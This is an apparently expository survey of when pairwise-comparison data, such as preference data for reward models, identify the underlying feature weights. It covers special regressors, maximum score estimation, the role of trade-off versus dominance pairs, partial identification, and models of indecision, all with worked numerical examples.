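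According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in conditional moment inequalities* (2015), one continuous feature may not be enough either. Suppose the difference in accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1, while the difference in brevity is either 0 or 3. With the true weights, the utility gaps lie between 0 and 2 when the brevity difference is 0, and between 3 and 5 when it is 3. These ranges do not overlap, so no pair from one group ties with a pair from the other, and the data show only that brevity has at least a third of the weight of accuracy.

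Balabdaoui and colleagues show that even a deliberately crude model, ordinary linear regression, recovers the right direction for any bounded increasing link if the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a multivariate normal one. Removing all the trade-off pairs from a normal distribution breaks this symmetry, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the link is unknown, choices can also identify rewards that are not weighted sums of features. Kallus considers a reward function that can give each answer to a prompt any score. Suppose the true gaps are some increasing function m of the gaps in a rival set of scores. In both sets, for any three answers, the gap between the first and third is the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. So m must satisfy m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b). If the gaps take enough different values, the only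 increasing functions that do this are m(a) = ca with c positive. Squaring fails, for example, because (1 + 1)² is 4 but 1² + 1² is 2. The choices therefore determine the scores for each prompt, up to a constant for that prompt and a scale shared by all prompts.

### What remains unknown

The scale of the weights is arbitrary, as it is whenever the size of the noise is unknown. This does not matter for predicting majorities or in Kallus's setting, where a separate limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point fixes the scale.

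The link itself remains unknown outside the observed range of utility gaps. Suppose the design contains all pairs in which both differences lie between 1 and 2. With weights of (2, 1), the gaps run from 3 to 6, and the choice probabilities from 95.3% to 99.8%. The trade-off (3, −2) has a gap of 4, which is within the range, so the analyst can predict its choice probability exactly, as 98.2%. The trade-off (1, −1) has a gap of 1, which is below the range. The more accurate answer wins a majority, but its share could be anywhere between 50% and 95.3%, so the analyst cannot tell from the survey whether people feel strongly about this trade-off or are almost indifferent.

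### Special regressors

A special regressor is a continuous feature that affects the choice in a known direction and varies widely enough to outweigh everything else that affects it. The economist Arthur Lewbel developed the method of using such a feature around 2000. Song and colleagues apply it to paired comparisons in which each option has a free score, and their version allows the other features to be yes-or-no.

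For example, if accuracy is the special regressor and its weight is fixed at 1, utility is measured in points of accuracy and a point of brevity is worth 0.5. When the first answer is one point briefer and x points more accurate, people choose it if x + 0.5 exceeds the noise. As x rises from −5 to 5, the share who choose it climbs from almost 0 to almost 1. The climb is centred at x = −0.5, where a half-point deficit in accuracy cancels the advantage in brevity.

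If the noise averages zero, the analyst can find the centre from an area without knowing the curve. The analyst takes the share choosing the first answer at each x, subtracts 1 wherever x is positive, and adds up the result over all x. In this example the area is 0.50, the value of a point of brevity. Song and colleagues estimate such areas from individual choices. They code each choice as 1 or 0, subtract 1 if x is positive, and divide by the density at that x, so that common values of x don't count for more than rare ones. They average these numbers to estimate the areas, then use ordinary least squares to get the free scores and the other weights.

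The area is correct only if x covers the whole range over which the curve rises. If x ranges only from −1 to 1, the calculation gives 0.37 instead of 0.50. If the survey contains only dominance pairs, so that x runs from 0 to 5, it gives −0.16, which would mean that people dislike brevity. The special regressor method therefore needs the trade-off pairs. Matching pairs with equal probabilities would still give the right ratio from those dominance pairs, provided that some pairs with a different brevity gap were available for comparison.

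The special regressor must vary widely enough to cancel every value that the rest of the utility gap, including the noise, can take. Kashaev (2018), in *Identification of semiparametric discrete outcome models with bounded covariates*, explains that this requires an unbounded range if the noise is unbounded, while a bounded range can be enough if the noise is bounded. Bontemps and Nauges confirm in simulations that the method performs well only when the range is large.

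A hole in the middle of the range can be just as harmful. In an example by Song and colleagues, the special regressor takes values only in (−5, −2) and (2, 5), and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. If one option's score exceeds the other's by 1, the total gap is above 3 when the regressor is above 2, so the first option always wins. When the regressor is below −2, the total gap is below −1, so the first option always loses. Score differences of 0.5 and −0.5 would produce the same results, so we cannot even tell from the data which option is better.

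Letting the regressor take every value from −5 to 5 solves the problem. When the regressor is −1, for example, the first option wins half the time if the score difference is 1, but only a quarter of the time if it is 0.5. All the information about the scores is in the range that the original design left out. A filter that keeps only pairs with a clear difference in accuracy would create the same kind of gap.

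The missing pairs do so much harm here because every remaining choice is certain. With a known logistic link, a regressor value of 3 would give a 98.2% chance of winning for a score difference of 1 and 97.1% for a difference of 0.5, so enough answers would let us tell the two differences apart.

The support condition is difficult to meet in real data. Song and colleagues analysed 1,230 games from the NBA's 2018–19 season, using the difference between the two teams' winning percentages as the special regressor. That difference cannot exceed 1, because each percentage is a fraction between 0 and 1. But they estimated that the Milwaukee Bucks were 1.981 above the New York Knicks on the same scale. No difference in winning percentages could offset that gap, so the application does not appear to satisfy the condition.

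Kashaev gets around this problem when people differ in how much they value a feature. If these weights follow a normal distribution whose average shifts with some observed characteristic, the analyst can work out the choice probabilities as if each person's weight were visible. Normally distributed weights have no upper or lower limit, so they can replace the missing range. But the analyst must again assume a curve, this time for people's tastes.

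### Noise that is the same for every pair

Inferring weights from the order of choice probabilities requires noise that does not depend on the pair. The special regressor method relaxes this a little. Song and colleagues note that the noise may depend on the other features, as long as it is independent of the special regressor once those features are fixed. *Simple Estimators for Binary Choice Models With Endogenous Regressors* (Dong and Lewbel, 2012) likewise allows the size of the noise to vary in unknown ways. But if the noise can vary freely from pair to pair, we can no longer infer trade-offs from dominance pairs. For example, weights of (2, 3), which favour brevity, reproduce the logistic probabilities at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly if the noise sizes for those pairs are 1.67, 1.4 and 2.

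## What do missing sign patterns hide when only the direction of choice is informative?

If the noise can vary freely from pair to pair, a majority of 99% may come from a large utility gap or from a small one that people find easy to judge. The analyst then learns only which option has the higher utility. The same happens when answers contain no noise, because people then always choose the option with the higher utility, whether the gap is large or tiny.

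The economist Charles Manski introduced the noisy version in 1975. It assumes only that the noise in every pair has a median of zero, so the first option is chosen more than half the time when w·δ is positive, less than half when it is negative, and exactly half when it is zero. *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) points out that the noise can otherwise have any shape, and that its size can depend on the pair in any way.

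*Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) traces the median-zero condition to a model in which each option's utility has its own noise. For example, if the two noise terms are drawn independently from any single distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero. The condition fails if something pulls people systematically towards one option, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first.

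### The cone of compatible weights

Under the median-zero assumption, a candidate weight vector v fits unlimited data if and only if v·δ and w·δ have the same sign, or are both zero, for every δ in the design.

If v·δ and the observed log-odds L have different signs for some pair, v predicts the wrong majority. If the signs agree for every pair, v can fit all the observed choice probabilities with a suitable noise size for each pair. When L is not zero, logistic noise of size (v·δ)/L gives exactly the observed probability, and this size is positive because the signs agree. When L is zero, v·δ is also zero, so v predicts 50% at any noise size. Knowing that the curve is logistic therefore doesn't help if its width can differ between pairs.

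Each pair confines the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, or to the plane itself if the pair is a tie. The identified set is the intersection of these regions. It is a cone because if a weight vector fits the choices, so does any positive multiple of it.

With two positive weights, a cone is a range of ratios w₁/w₂. In a pair with δ = (1, −k), the more accurate answer wins a majority exactly when this ratio is greater than k. If the true weights are (2, 1), the pair (1, −1) shows that the ratio is above 1, and the pair (1, −3) shows that it is below 3. Every ratio in between fits both pairs. The pair (1, −2) would split evenly, which would show that the ratio is exactly 2.

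One answer settles the direction of a pair if there is no noise, but otherwise the analyst needs enough answers to see which side has the majority. If the true probability of choosing one side is 73%, 11 answers give the right majority about 95% of the time, but if it is 52%, the same reliability takes about 1,700. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that near-ties can make even prediction impractical. If the noise distribution is continuous at zero, as the logistic and normal distributions are, no method can guarantee accurate predictions from a reasonable number of comparisons for every possible source of pairs.

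### Dominance pairs say nothing about trade-offs

Suppose all the true weights are positive and people see only dominance pairs, in which one answer is better on every feature. Under any non-negative weights that are not all zero, the majority chooses the better answer in every pair. With two features, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1000) therefore fit the majority choices as well as (2, 1) does.

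Dominance pairs with a tie on some feature add very little information. A majority at (1, 0) shows that accuracy has a positive weight, but not how large it is. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) showed that accuracy outweighs brevity when all pairs shared a curve. They add no information if the noise can vary between pairs and the analyst already knows that the weights are positive.

Testing on new pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem. Ge and colleagues distinguish between predicting answers and recovering weights, which they assume are non-negative and sum to one. When answers are noise-free, the number of comparisons needed to predict new ones grows only in proportion to the number of features. But for many sources of pairs, even noise-free answers are not enough to recover the weights. In the extreme case of dominance pairs, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict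 every new answer perfectly, yet they predict opposite choices in every trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

### One trade-off pattern can be enough

As Manski and Thompson explain, the analyst can tell two weight vectors apart only from pairs that the vectors rank differently. All positive weight vectors rank a dominance pair the same way, so only trade-offs can separate them. A single kind of trade-off is enough if the design covers it fully.

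Suppose the analyst knows that all the weights are positive. If the design includes every feature difference with one particular trade-off pattern, without ties, then the majorities determine the weights up to a positive multiple, for any number of features.

For the proof, let w be the true weights and v another positive vector that fits. Pick a feature i with a plus sign in the pattern and a feature j with a minus sign. Suppose wᵢ/wⱼ and vᵢ/vⱼ differ, and choose a number t between them. Consider a pair with a difference of 1 on feature i, −t on feature j, and very small differences with the required signs on all other features. The utility gap is close to wᵢ − twⱼ under w and to vᵢ − tvⱼ under v. These numbers have opposite signs, so w and v imply opposite choices for the pair, which contradicts the assumption that v fits.

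So wᵢ/wⱼ = vᵢ/vⱼ whenever feature i has a plus sign and feature j has a minus sign. A trade-off pattern has at least one of each, so the ratios also agree for two features with the same sign, because both can be compared with a feature of the opposite sign. Therefore v is a positive multiple of w.

The disagreement in this proof remains after small changes to the pair, so a random sample of pairs also works if the sampling can produce pairs in every part of the pattern. The differences can also all be small, because halving every entry of δ doesn't change which option is better.

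To see how this works with three features, let accuracy, brevity and courtesy have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and let every pair have the pattern (+, +, −). Accuracy and brevity are then always on the same side, so people never choose between them. For pairs of the form (1, 0.01, −t), the majority changes sides at t = 2.01. For (0.01, 1, −t), it changes at t = 1.02. With the weight of courtesy set to 1, these two ties give the equations

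w₁ + 0.01w₂ = 2.01

0.01w₁ + w₂ = 1.02

The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Courtesy serves as a common yardstick for the other two features.

### When the signs of the weights are unknown

The proof relied on knowing that more of each feature is better. Suppose instead that people like accuracy and prefer longer answers, so the weights are (2, −1). In a (+, −) pair, the first answer is more accurate and longer, so it always wins. The trade-offs are now in the (+, +) pairs, where the first answer is more accurate but shorter. It wins at (1, 1), where the gap is 1, and loses at (1, 3), where the gap is −1.

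With more features, if no weight is zero, the only kind of pair that fails to reveal the ratios of the weights is the one whose sign pattern matches theirs. Every term of w·δ then has the same sign, so even full coverage of that kind reveals only the signs of the weights. Every other kind includes some ties, and the majority choice switches from one option to the other across them. These ties fill part of the plane w·δ = 0, which is enough to determine the whole plane and therefore the direction of the weights.

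A designer who does not know the signs can therefore cover any two kinds of pair, because at most one can be uninformative. The designer can tell from the first kind's results whether the second is needed. If the majorities within the first kind go both ways, that kind is enough to determine the direction. If they all go the same way, the signs are now known, and any other kind will supply the ratios. With only two features there are just two kinds, so the designer may need both.

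### Gaps inside a pattern

Including some trade-off pairs is not enough to recover the weight ratio. Suppose that the first answer is always more accurate and less brief, but loses at most half a point of brevity for each point of accuracy it gains, so that −0.5 ≤ δ₂/δ₁ < 0. Every pair then has the pattern (+, −), and with weights of (2, 1), the more accurate answer wins every majority. Even if the differences fill the whole permitted range, unlimited comparisons show only that w₁/w₂ is greater than 0.5, so ratios of 0.6 and 600 both fit.

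In the most demanding pair in this design, people must give up half a point of brevity to gain a point of accuracy, and they accept. Only a pair in which they refuse the trade can put an upper limit on the ratio. They refuse when they would lose more than two points of brevity for each point of accuracy, so the missing pairs are those with δ₂/δ₁ below −2.

When the curve was unknown but common to every pair, any open region of feature differences determined the direction of the weights. When only the direction of choice is informative, the region must also contain a tie in its interior. Whether it does depends on the weights, which the designer does not know in advance.

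Filters that remove close calls create a similar gap. Suppose accuracy and brevity vary continuously from 0 to 5, and only pairs with a utility gap of at least 2 are kept. The remaining pairs cover much of the (+, −) pattern, and the majority favors accuracy in some and brevity in others. The tightest limits come from (3.5, −5), where accuracy wins by just enough to stay in the data, and (1.5, −5), where brevity does. Together they show only that the ratio of accuracy's weight to brevity's lies between 1.43 and 3.33. If choice probabilities were also informative and followed a known logistic curve, the same two pairs would determine both weights.

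In *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response. Asymptotic properties of the maximum score estimator* (1985), Manski proves that this failure is general. If no feature difference δ is longer than M and every utility gap is at least c > 0 in size, the weights are not identifiable even up to scale, because changing the weight vector by less than c/M cannot reverse any majority.

### Features with few possible values

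Yes-or-no features allow only differences of −1, 0 and 1. With two such features, the only trade-off is (1, −1), or (−1, 1) if the answers are swapped. If the choice shows that w₁ is greater than w₂, any ratio above 1 fits. The exact ratio is identifiable only if the two weights are equal.

With three features there are 13 kinds of pair, counting ties as separate patterns, and six of them are trade-offs. Suppose that accuracy, brevity and courtesy have weights of 2, 1 and 1.5, and call the unknown weights a, b and c. Four of the trade-offs are informative:

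| Feature difference | True utility gap | What the majority shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | a > b |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | a > c |
| (0, 1, −1) | −0.5 | c > b |
| (1, −1, −1) | −0.5 | a < b + c |

The results for (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) follow from these. If we scale the weights to sum to one, the true values are 0.44 for accuracy, 0.22 for brevity and 0.33 for courtesy. The identified set is a triangle in which accuracy can have any weight from 0.33 to 0.5, brevity from 0 to 0.33 and courtesy from 0.25 to 0.5. More answers cannot shrink this triangle, and the design contains no other pairs. For any true positive weights, the six trade-offs can only place them in one of 12 regions like this one or on a border between regions.

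Ties occur at the borders. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2022) shows that each independent tie removes one dimension from the identified set. If the weights a, b and c on accuracy, brevity and courtesy were 2, 1 and 1, both (1, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1) would be ties. Together they would imply a = b + c and b = c, which determines the direction of the weights exactly.

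*Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors* (Komarova, 2009) gives a procedure for finding the limits on each weight by eliminating the others one at a time. We can find the limits on accuracy relative to brevity by setting b = 1. From the table, c must then be less than a and greater than both a − 1 and 1. Such a c exists exactly when both lower limits are below a. Since a − 1 is always below a, the only remaining condition is a > 1. Accuracy therefore has more weight than brevity, but there is no upper limit on how much more.

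The same approach shows which new majorities the analyst can predict. Komarova finds the smallest and largest utility gaps that the identified set allows for a new pair. If both have the same sign, the majority is certain. For (2, −1, −1), every weight vector in the triangle gives a positive gap. For (2, −3, 0), the gap may be positive or negative, so the survey does not determine the majority.

Using more values per feature narrows the range of possible ratios. Suppose the true ratio of accuracy to brevity is 2.2, and the design includes every trade-off with whole-number differences from 1 to 5. The pairs that bound the ratio most closely are (1, −2) and (2, −5), which place it between 2 and 2.5. (Dominance pairs with the same whole-number differences left a range of 2 to 3, and only with a common curve.) Allowing differences up to 10 adds the pair (4, −9) and narrows the range to between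 2 and 2.25. Komarova proves for three features that, under suitable conditions, the possible width of the range shrinks in proportion to the spacing between values.

Even a fairly rich set of feature values can leave a noticeable range of possible weights. One of Komarova's examples has 88 combinations of feature values and true weights of 1, 1.25 and −0.5. With the first weight fixed at 1, the second can be anywhere between 1 and 1.6, and the third between −0.6 and −0.43. In a simulation with 5,000 observations and noise that depended on the features, the estimated ranges were almost identical to these. The logistic model gave single estimates of 1.48 for the second weight and −0.54 for the third. Both are inside the ranges, but 1.48 is well away from the true 1.25.

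### Manski's conditions for a unique direction

Manski's 1985 paper shows that the rank condition and a large-support condition together guarantee a unique direction without assuming positive weights. The large-support condition requires at least one feature with a non-zero weight whose difference has positive density everywhere on the real line, whatever the other differences are.

To see why this works, suppose that accuracy is the feature with large support, and scale its weight to 1. If the other differences are fixed and the difference in accuracy varies, the majority changes sides at some point. Because the other differences satisfy the rank condition, a rival weight vector that also gives accuracy a weight of 1 but differs elsewhere implies a different turning point for some of their values. The two vectors predict opposite majorities for pairs between the two turning points, so those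 pairs contradict one of the vectors. A rival that gives accuracy a zero or negative weight is also ruled out, because it predicts the wrong direction when the difference in accuracy is large enough.

Real rating scales are bounded, but the condition is stronger than necessary. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature differences need only cover some neighbourhood of zero, however small. Every plane of ties passes through zero, so any such neighbourhood contains part of the true plane. The theorem on a single trade-off pattern needs even less coverage but assumes positive weights.

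A constant advantage for one side would change this. Suppose people add 1 to the utility of whichever answer they see first, and the two answers never differ by more than 0.3 on either feature. With weights of (2, 1), the features can contribute at most 0.9 in either direction, so people always choose the first answer. The design must include larger differences to produce pairs in which the two answers tie.

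### The maximum score estimator

Manski's estimator looks for the weights that predict the most choices correctly. The maximum score estimate is the set of weight vectors for which the chosen option has the higher utility in as many comparisons as possible. With the true weights at (2, 1), suppose that ten people judge each of three pairs, and seven of the ten choose the better option each time. The scores are:

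| Ratio w₁/w₂ | (1, −1) | (2, −3) | (1, −3) | Correct predictions out of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Above 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 |

All ratios between 1.5 and 3 share the highest score. The score changes only in steps, so its slope is no guide to where to search. Manski and Thompson's algorithm instead searches along whole circles of weight vectors, because every step in the score along a given circle is easy to find.

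Ordinary logistic regression is easier to compute, but it can be wrong when the noise varies between pairs. Suppose people find the pair (1, −1) hard to judge, so its noise size is 5, while the noise size for (1, −3) is 1. The more accurate answer then wins 55% of the time in the first pair and 27% in the second. A logistic model fits both figures perfectly with weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, a ratio of 1.33. It predicts that most people will choose the briefer answer at (2, −3), when most actually choose the more accurate one. The two majorities alone give a wide range for the ratio, from 1 to 3, but that range contains the true value.

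Manski and Thompson found biases of this kind in simulations with 25 to 400 observations. The bias of the logistic estimates varied substantially with how the noise depended on the features. It was very close to the bias that unlimited data would produce, so collecting more answers would not have removed it.

The maximum score estimator's robustness comes with slow convergence. When the weights are identifiable, its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, whereas most estimators' error shrinks with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many answers instead of 100. Only pairs close to a tie can distinguish nearby weight vectors, and fewer pairs are close enough as the estimate improves. Liu and colleagues also note that the standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is not valid here.

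*A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) dealt with part of the problem by smoothing the steps. The smoothed estimator converges faster and is normally distributed in large samples if the choice probabilities are smooth enough. Liu and colleagues reach the square-root rate by replacing the steps with a concave curve, such as the one used in logistic regression. But they require the choice probability to depend on the features only through the utility gap, and the feature differences to follow a suitable distribution, such as a multivariate normal. The first requirement removes much of the freedom that made Manski's model attractive. Comparisons are also rarely independent, since one person may judge many pairs and one answer may appear in many of them. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that the original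 estimator still converges on the right weights under dependence of this general kind.

### Reporting the whole set

Many economists now estimate the identified set and treat a unique answer as a special case. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) recommends starting with weak assumptions and reporting how each additional one changes the set. The pairs (1, −1) and (1, −3) show how much the assumptions can matter. With weights (2, 1), the more accurate answer wins 73.1% of the time in the first pair, but the briefer answer wins 73.1% of the time in the second.

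| Assumption about the noise | What the two pairs show |
| --- | --- |
| Median zero in each pair | w₁/w₂ is between 1 and 3 |
| The same unknown curve for all pairs | w₁/w₂ = 2 |
| The same logistic curve of known width for all pairs | w = (2, 1) |

The second row holds because equal majorities imply equal gaps when the noise is the same in both pairs, so w₁ − w₂ = 3w₂ − w₁. The first row does not require equal noise.

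Komarova shows that when features have few values and no pair is an exact tie, the chance of getting any part of the set wrong falls exponentially with the sample size. If one pair is an exact tie, the maximum score estimate does not converge. Suppose a survey contains (1, −1), (1, −2) and (1, −3), and the population splits evenly on (1, −2). The true ratio is then exactly 2, but in any real sample one side will usually be slightly ahead. The estimate is therefore a range of 1 to 2 about half the time and 2 to 3 the other half, no matter how many people answer.

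*Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) uses this instability. Its estimator keeps the values that belong to the estimated set with a probability above some threshold between one half and one. In this example it keeps only a ratio of 2, which is the only ratio in both ranges if we include the endpoints. The paper applies the estimator to the 2019 UK general election to study how a constituency's vote to leave the European Union was related to whether the incumbent party kept the seat. The resulting set was smaller than the maximum score set and had fewer dimensions.

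*Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2020) provides confidence sets that are valid at any sample size, whether or not the weights are identifiable. The method uses the fact that, under the true weights, each answer agrees with the predicted direction with probability at least one half, so there should be at least as many agreements as heads from a fair coin, apart from chance. For example, a ratio of 4 implies that people choose the more accurate answer at least half the time at (1, −3). If only 3 of 10 people choose it, this could easily be chance, since a fair coin gives 3 heads or fewer 17% of the time. If only 30 of 100 do, the probability is about 4 in 100,000, and the analyst can reject the ratio. The full test combines many such checks across pairs.

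A narrow estimated set does not always mean the estimate is precise. Komarova analysed 753 married women's decisions about whether to work, using their education, experience, age and number of young children. The women had 670 different combinations of these features, so most combinations had only one observation. No set of weights fitted the majority choice observed in every combination. Maximum score estimation gave a weight on experience, relative to education, of between 0.92 and 0.94. Minimizing the number of misclassified combinations gave a range that did not overlap with this one, from 1.04 to 1.07.

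## Which features of human judgement show only in certain kinds of pair?

People may respond to trade-offs in special ways. They may refuse any option with a serious flaw, be unable to decide, or count the advantages on each side without weighing them. Apart from the salient feature model, in which people overlook some features, the models so far treat a trade-off like any other utility gap, with its gains and losses combined. Models that include these habits have extra parameters, such as thresholds, which the analyst must also infer from choices.

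If changing a parameter doesn't change the choice probabilities for any pair in the design, every value of that parameter fits the data equally well, so no amount of data from that design can identify it. A survey of dominance pairs therefore can't estimate a parameter that affects only trade-off pairs. Such a survey may determine the weights exactly and still lead to wrong predictions about trade-offs.

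*A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a simple rule with such a parameter, M. A person prefers one option to another only if its largest gain on any feature is more than M times its largest loss. In a dominance pair, the better option has no losses, so people prefer it whatever M is. In the trade-off (2, −1), where the first option is better by 2 on one feature and worse by 1 on another, people prefer the first option only if M is less than 2.

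In simulations, Dubey and colleagues recovered M from choices with an average error of 0.038 for true values between 0.5 and 3, but they have no data from people. They also report that their rule disagreed with weighted addition on 86.5% of 5,000 random pairs with three features. That figure looks too high, because the two rules agree on all dominance pairs, which would make up about a quarter of the pairs if the features were independent.

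### Total evidence and net evidence

Flanigan and Si distinguish a painful choice from one that hardly matters. In the linear version of their model, each feature provides evidence for the option that is ahead on it. The amount of evidence is the feature's weight, wⱼ, times the size of the difference, |δⱼ|. The total evidence is r = Σ wⱼ|δⱼ|, and the net evidence is κ = Σ wⱼδⱼ, which is the ordinary utility gap.

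The model has two thresholds, τᵣ and τ_κ. A person is indifferent if the total evidence r is below τᵣ. If r is large enough, the person is conflicted when the evidence on the two sides nearly cancels (|κ| < τ_κ × r) and otherwise has a clear preference. With both thresholds at zero and a logistic curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The table uses the weights (2, 1) and a conflict threshold of 0.25, and assumes that r is above τᵣ in every pair.

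| Feature difference | Total r | Net κ | Size of κ divided by r | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | Clear preference |
| (2, −1) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | Clear preference |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | Clear preference |
| (1, −3) | 5 | −1 | 0.2 | Conflict |
| (1, −2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | Conflict |

In a dominance pair with the better option first, no δⱼ is negative. The weights are also non-negative, so wⱼδⱼ = wⱼ|δⱼ| for every feature, and summing over features gives κ = r. With the better option second, κ = −r. In both cases |κ| = r, so conflict would require r < τ_κ × r, which is impossible because τ_κ is at most 1. If answers contain no noise, people therefore never report conflict in a dominance pair, and every threshold from 0 to 1 fits the data.

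The indifference threshold is easier to find because it depends only on total evidence, which can be large or small in any sign pattern. Researchers can therefore locate it with dominance pairs by making the differences smaller until people no longer prefer either option.

A single trade-off pattern is enough to reveal the conflict threshold. Suppose people can answer "undecided" and the survey contains every pair of the form (1, −t). With the values in the table, people are conflicted when t is between 1.2 and 3.33. In general, if ρ = w₁/w₂, these limits are ρ(1 − τ_κ)/(1 + τ_κ) and ρ(1 + τ_κ)/(1 − τ_κ), and their product is ρ². Here the product is 4, so ρ = 2, and either limit then gives τ_κ = 0.25.

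Noise can make the conflict threshold visible in dominance pairs, but only if the analyst trusts the noise model. Flanigan and Si set the probability of choosing the first option to F(κ − τ_κ r) and that of choosing the second to F(−κ − τ_κ r), where F is the link function. The remaining answers are "undecided". With logistic noise of size 1, people facing the pair (1, 1) choose the better answer 90.5% of the time and the worse one 2.3%, and are undecided 7.2%. The log-odds of choosing the better and worse answers are 2.25 and −3.75, which equal 3(1 − τ_κ) and −3(1 + τ_κ), so τ_κ is again 0.25. But if the undecided answers came from people who were not paying attention, the calculation would produce a meaningless threshold.

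### Forcing people to choose

Most surveys do not offer "undecided" as an answer, so conflicted people must choose by some other rule. Someone with weights (2, 1) might choose by the feature that matters most to them. In pairs of the form (1, −t), they would then choose the more accurate answer until t reached 3.33, and the analyst would infer a weight ratio of 3.33 instead of 2. Someone who always picked the briefer answer when conflicted, perhaps because it resembled their own writing, would appear to have a ratio of 1.2. Someone who tossed a coin when conflicted would split evenly at every t between 1.2 and 3.33, although any fixed weights make only one of those pairs a tie.

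Flanigan and Si simulated these three habits. In each decision, a rule selected one of five candidates, who differed on five features. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random and set both thresholds to 0.25. The learner chose the questions with the highest expected information and assumed that every answer followed the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption was correct when the simulated person had a clear preference. In a dominance pair with enough total evidence, all three habits would therefore produce the same answers as the Bradley–Terry model, so such pairs could not have exposed the problem.

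The error in the learned weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error, but it was negligible when the simulated person followed the Bradley–Terry model even under conflict. The direction of the error usually reflected the person's habit. When simulated people fell back on their most important feature, the learned weight on that feature was too high in 38 of the 40 runs. When they chose the candidate most like themselves, the learned weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40.

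The damage to decisions depends on how one measures it. Regret is the utility lost by following the learned rule, calculated with the true weights. The table gives average regret as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret as a share of the largest possible gap.

| What an indifferent or conflicted person does | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
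| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is small because the learned weights usually point in roughly the right direction, which is enough to find a good candidate in most random sets. Losses are large in the worst case, which is the single decision where the learned weights do the most harm. Following the most important feature does less harm in the worst case than flipping a coin, because its errors favour a feature that matters.

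These figures may understate the problem for people who care about all five features equally. The true weights were usually concentrated on one or two features, so net evidence was close to total evidence in most pairs. This made conflict less common than it would be for those people.

### Allowing "undecided" as an answer

An undecided answer can be more informative than a forced choice. Suppose we know that τ_κ is 0.25 and that answers contain no noise. If a person is conflicted at (1, −2), the ratio of their weights must be between 1.2 and 3.33. Even an unbiased forced choice at the same pair would show only whether the ratio was above or below 2.

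In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared learners over 100 questions, measuring error as the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, which is at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used undecided answers had an error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and of 0.014 after 100. A learner given forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly had an error of 0.16. A learner that discarded undecided answers did worst, at 0.34, because discarding them removes close trade-offs, much as a filter does. Asking people whether they were conflicted or merely indifferent improved accuracy very little. The learner that used undecided answers did nearly as well when it had to estimate the thresholds itself.

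The size of this gain depends on some favourable assumptions. The simulated people reported their indecision faithfully, but Flanigan and Si note that real people may say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. They also warn that the benefit may be smaller when the learner does not select the questions. The model also puts no noise on the boundary of indifference, so each answer in the four-answer version shows exactly which side of that boundary the pair is on, whereas real answers would be less exact.

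There is some evidence that people are undecided about some comparisons. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across three comparisons, 18 of the 20 people showed at least one sign of indecision, and 8 showed signs on at least two comparisons. The signs were broad and included hedges such as "probably". But one participant expected to lose sleep over choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without one.

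### Priorities about the whole rule

Some priorities may not show up in any comparison of two outcomes in a single case, whatever its sign pattern. Suppose a rule must allocate two equally valuable goods between Ann and Ben, one good at a time. Ann is the respondent's sister, and the respondent weights equality at 0.9 and helping family at 0.1. Giving each person one good scores 0.9 for equality and 0.05 for family, for a total of 0.95. Giving both to Ann scores 0.10.

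Now the researcher asks who should get the first good. Equality favours giving it to Ann if Ben will get the second good, and to Ben if Ann will get the second. Flanigan and Si assume that respondents give equal weight to every way the rest of the rule might work. The equality considerations then cancel exactly, so only the preference for family affects the answer. The same happens with the second good. A learner that takes the answers at face value gives both goods to Ann, which scores 0.10 when a score of 0.95 was possible.

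They prove that when a priority cancels like this in every comparison, its weight could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1, because changing the weight affects the choice probabilities only through the scale of the noise. Equality, proportional shares for different groups and equal treatment of comparable people can all cancel in this way.

A priority that cancels only partly can be just as misleading. Suppose the respondent wants Ann to receive 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and measures unfairness by adding the squares of the deviations from these shares. With two goods, giving them one each has an unfairness of 0.02, giving both to Ann 0.32, and giving both to Ben 0.72. Giving a good to Ann rather than Ben therefore reduces unfairness by 0.70 if Ben is getting the other one, while giving it to Ben rather than Ann reduces unfairness by only 0.30 if Ann is getting the other one.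 Averaged over these two cases, the respondent's answers favour Ann for each good. An ordinary utility model fits these answers perfectly and gives Ann both goods, although the respondent wants a nearly even split.

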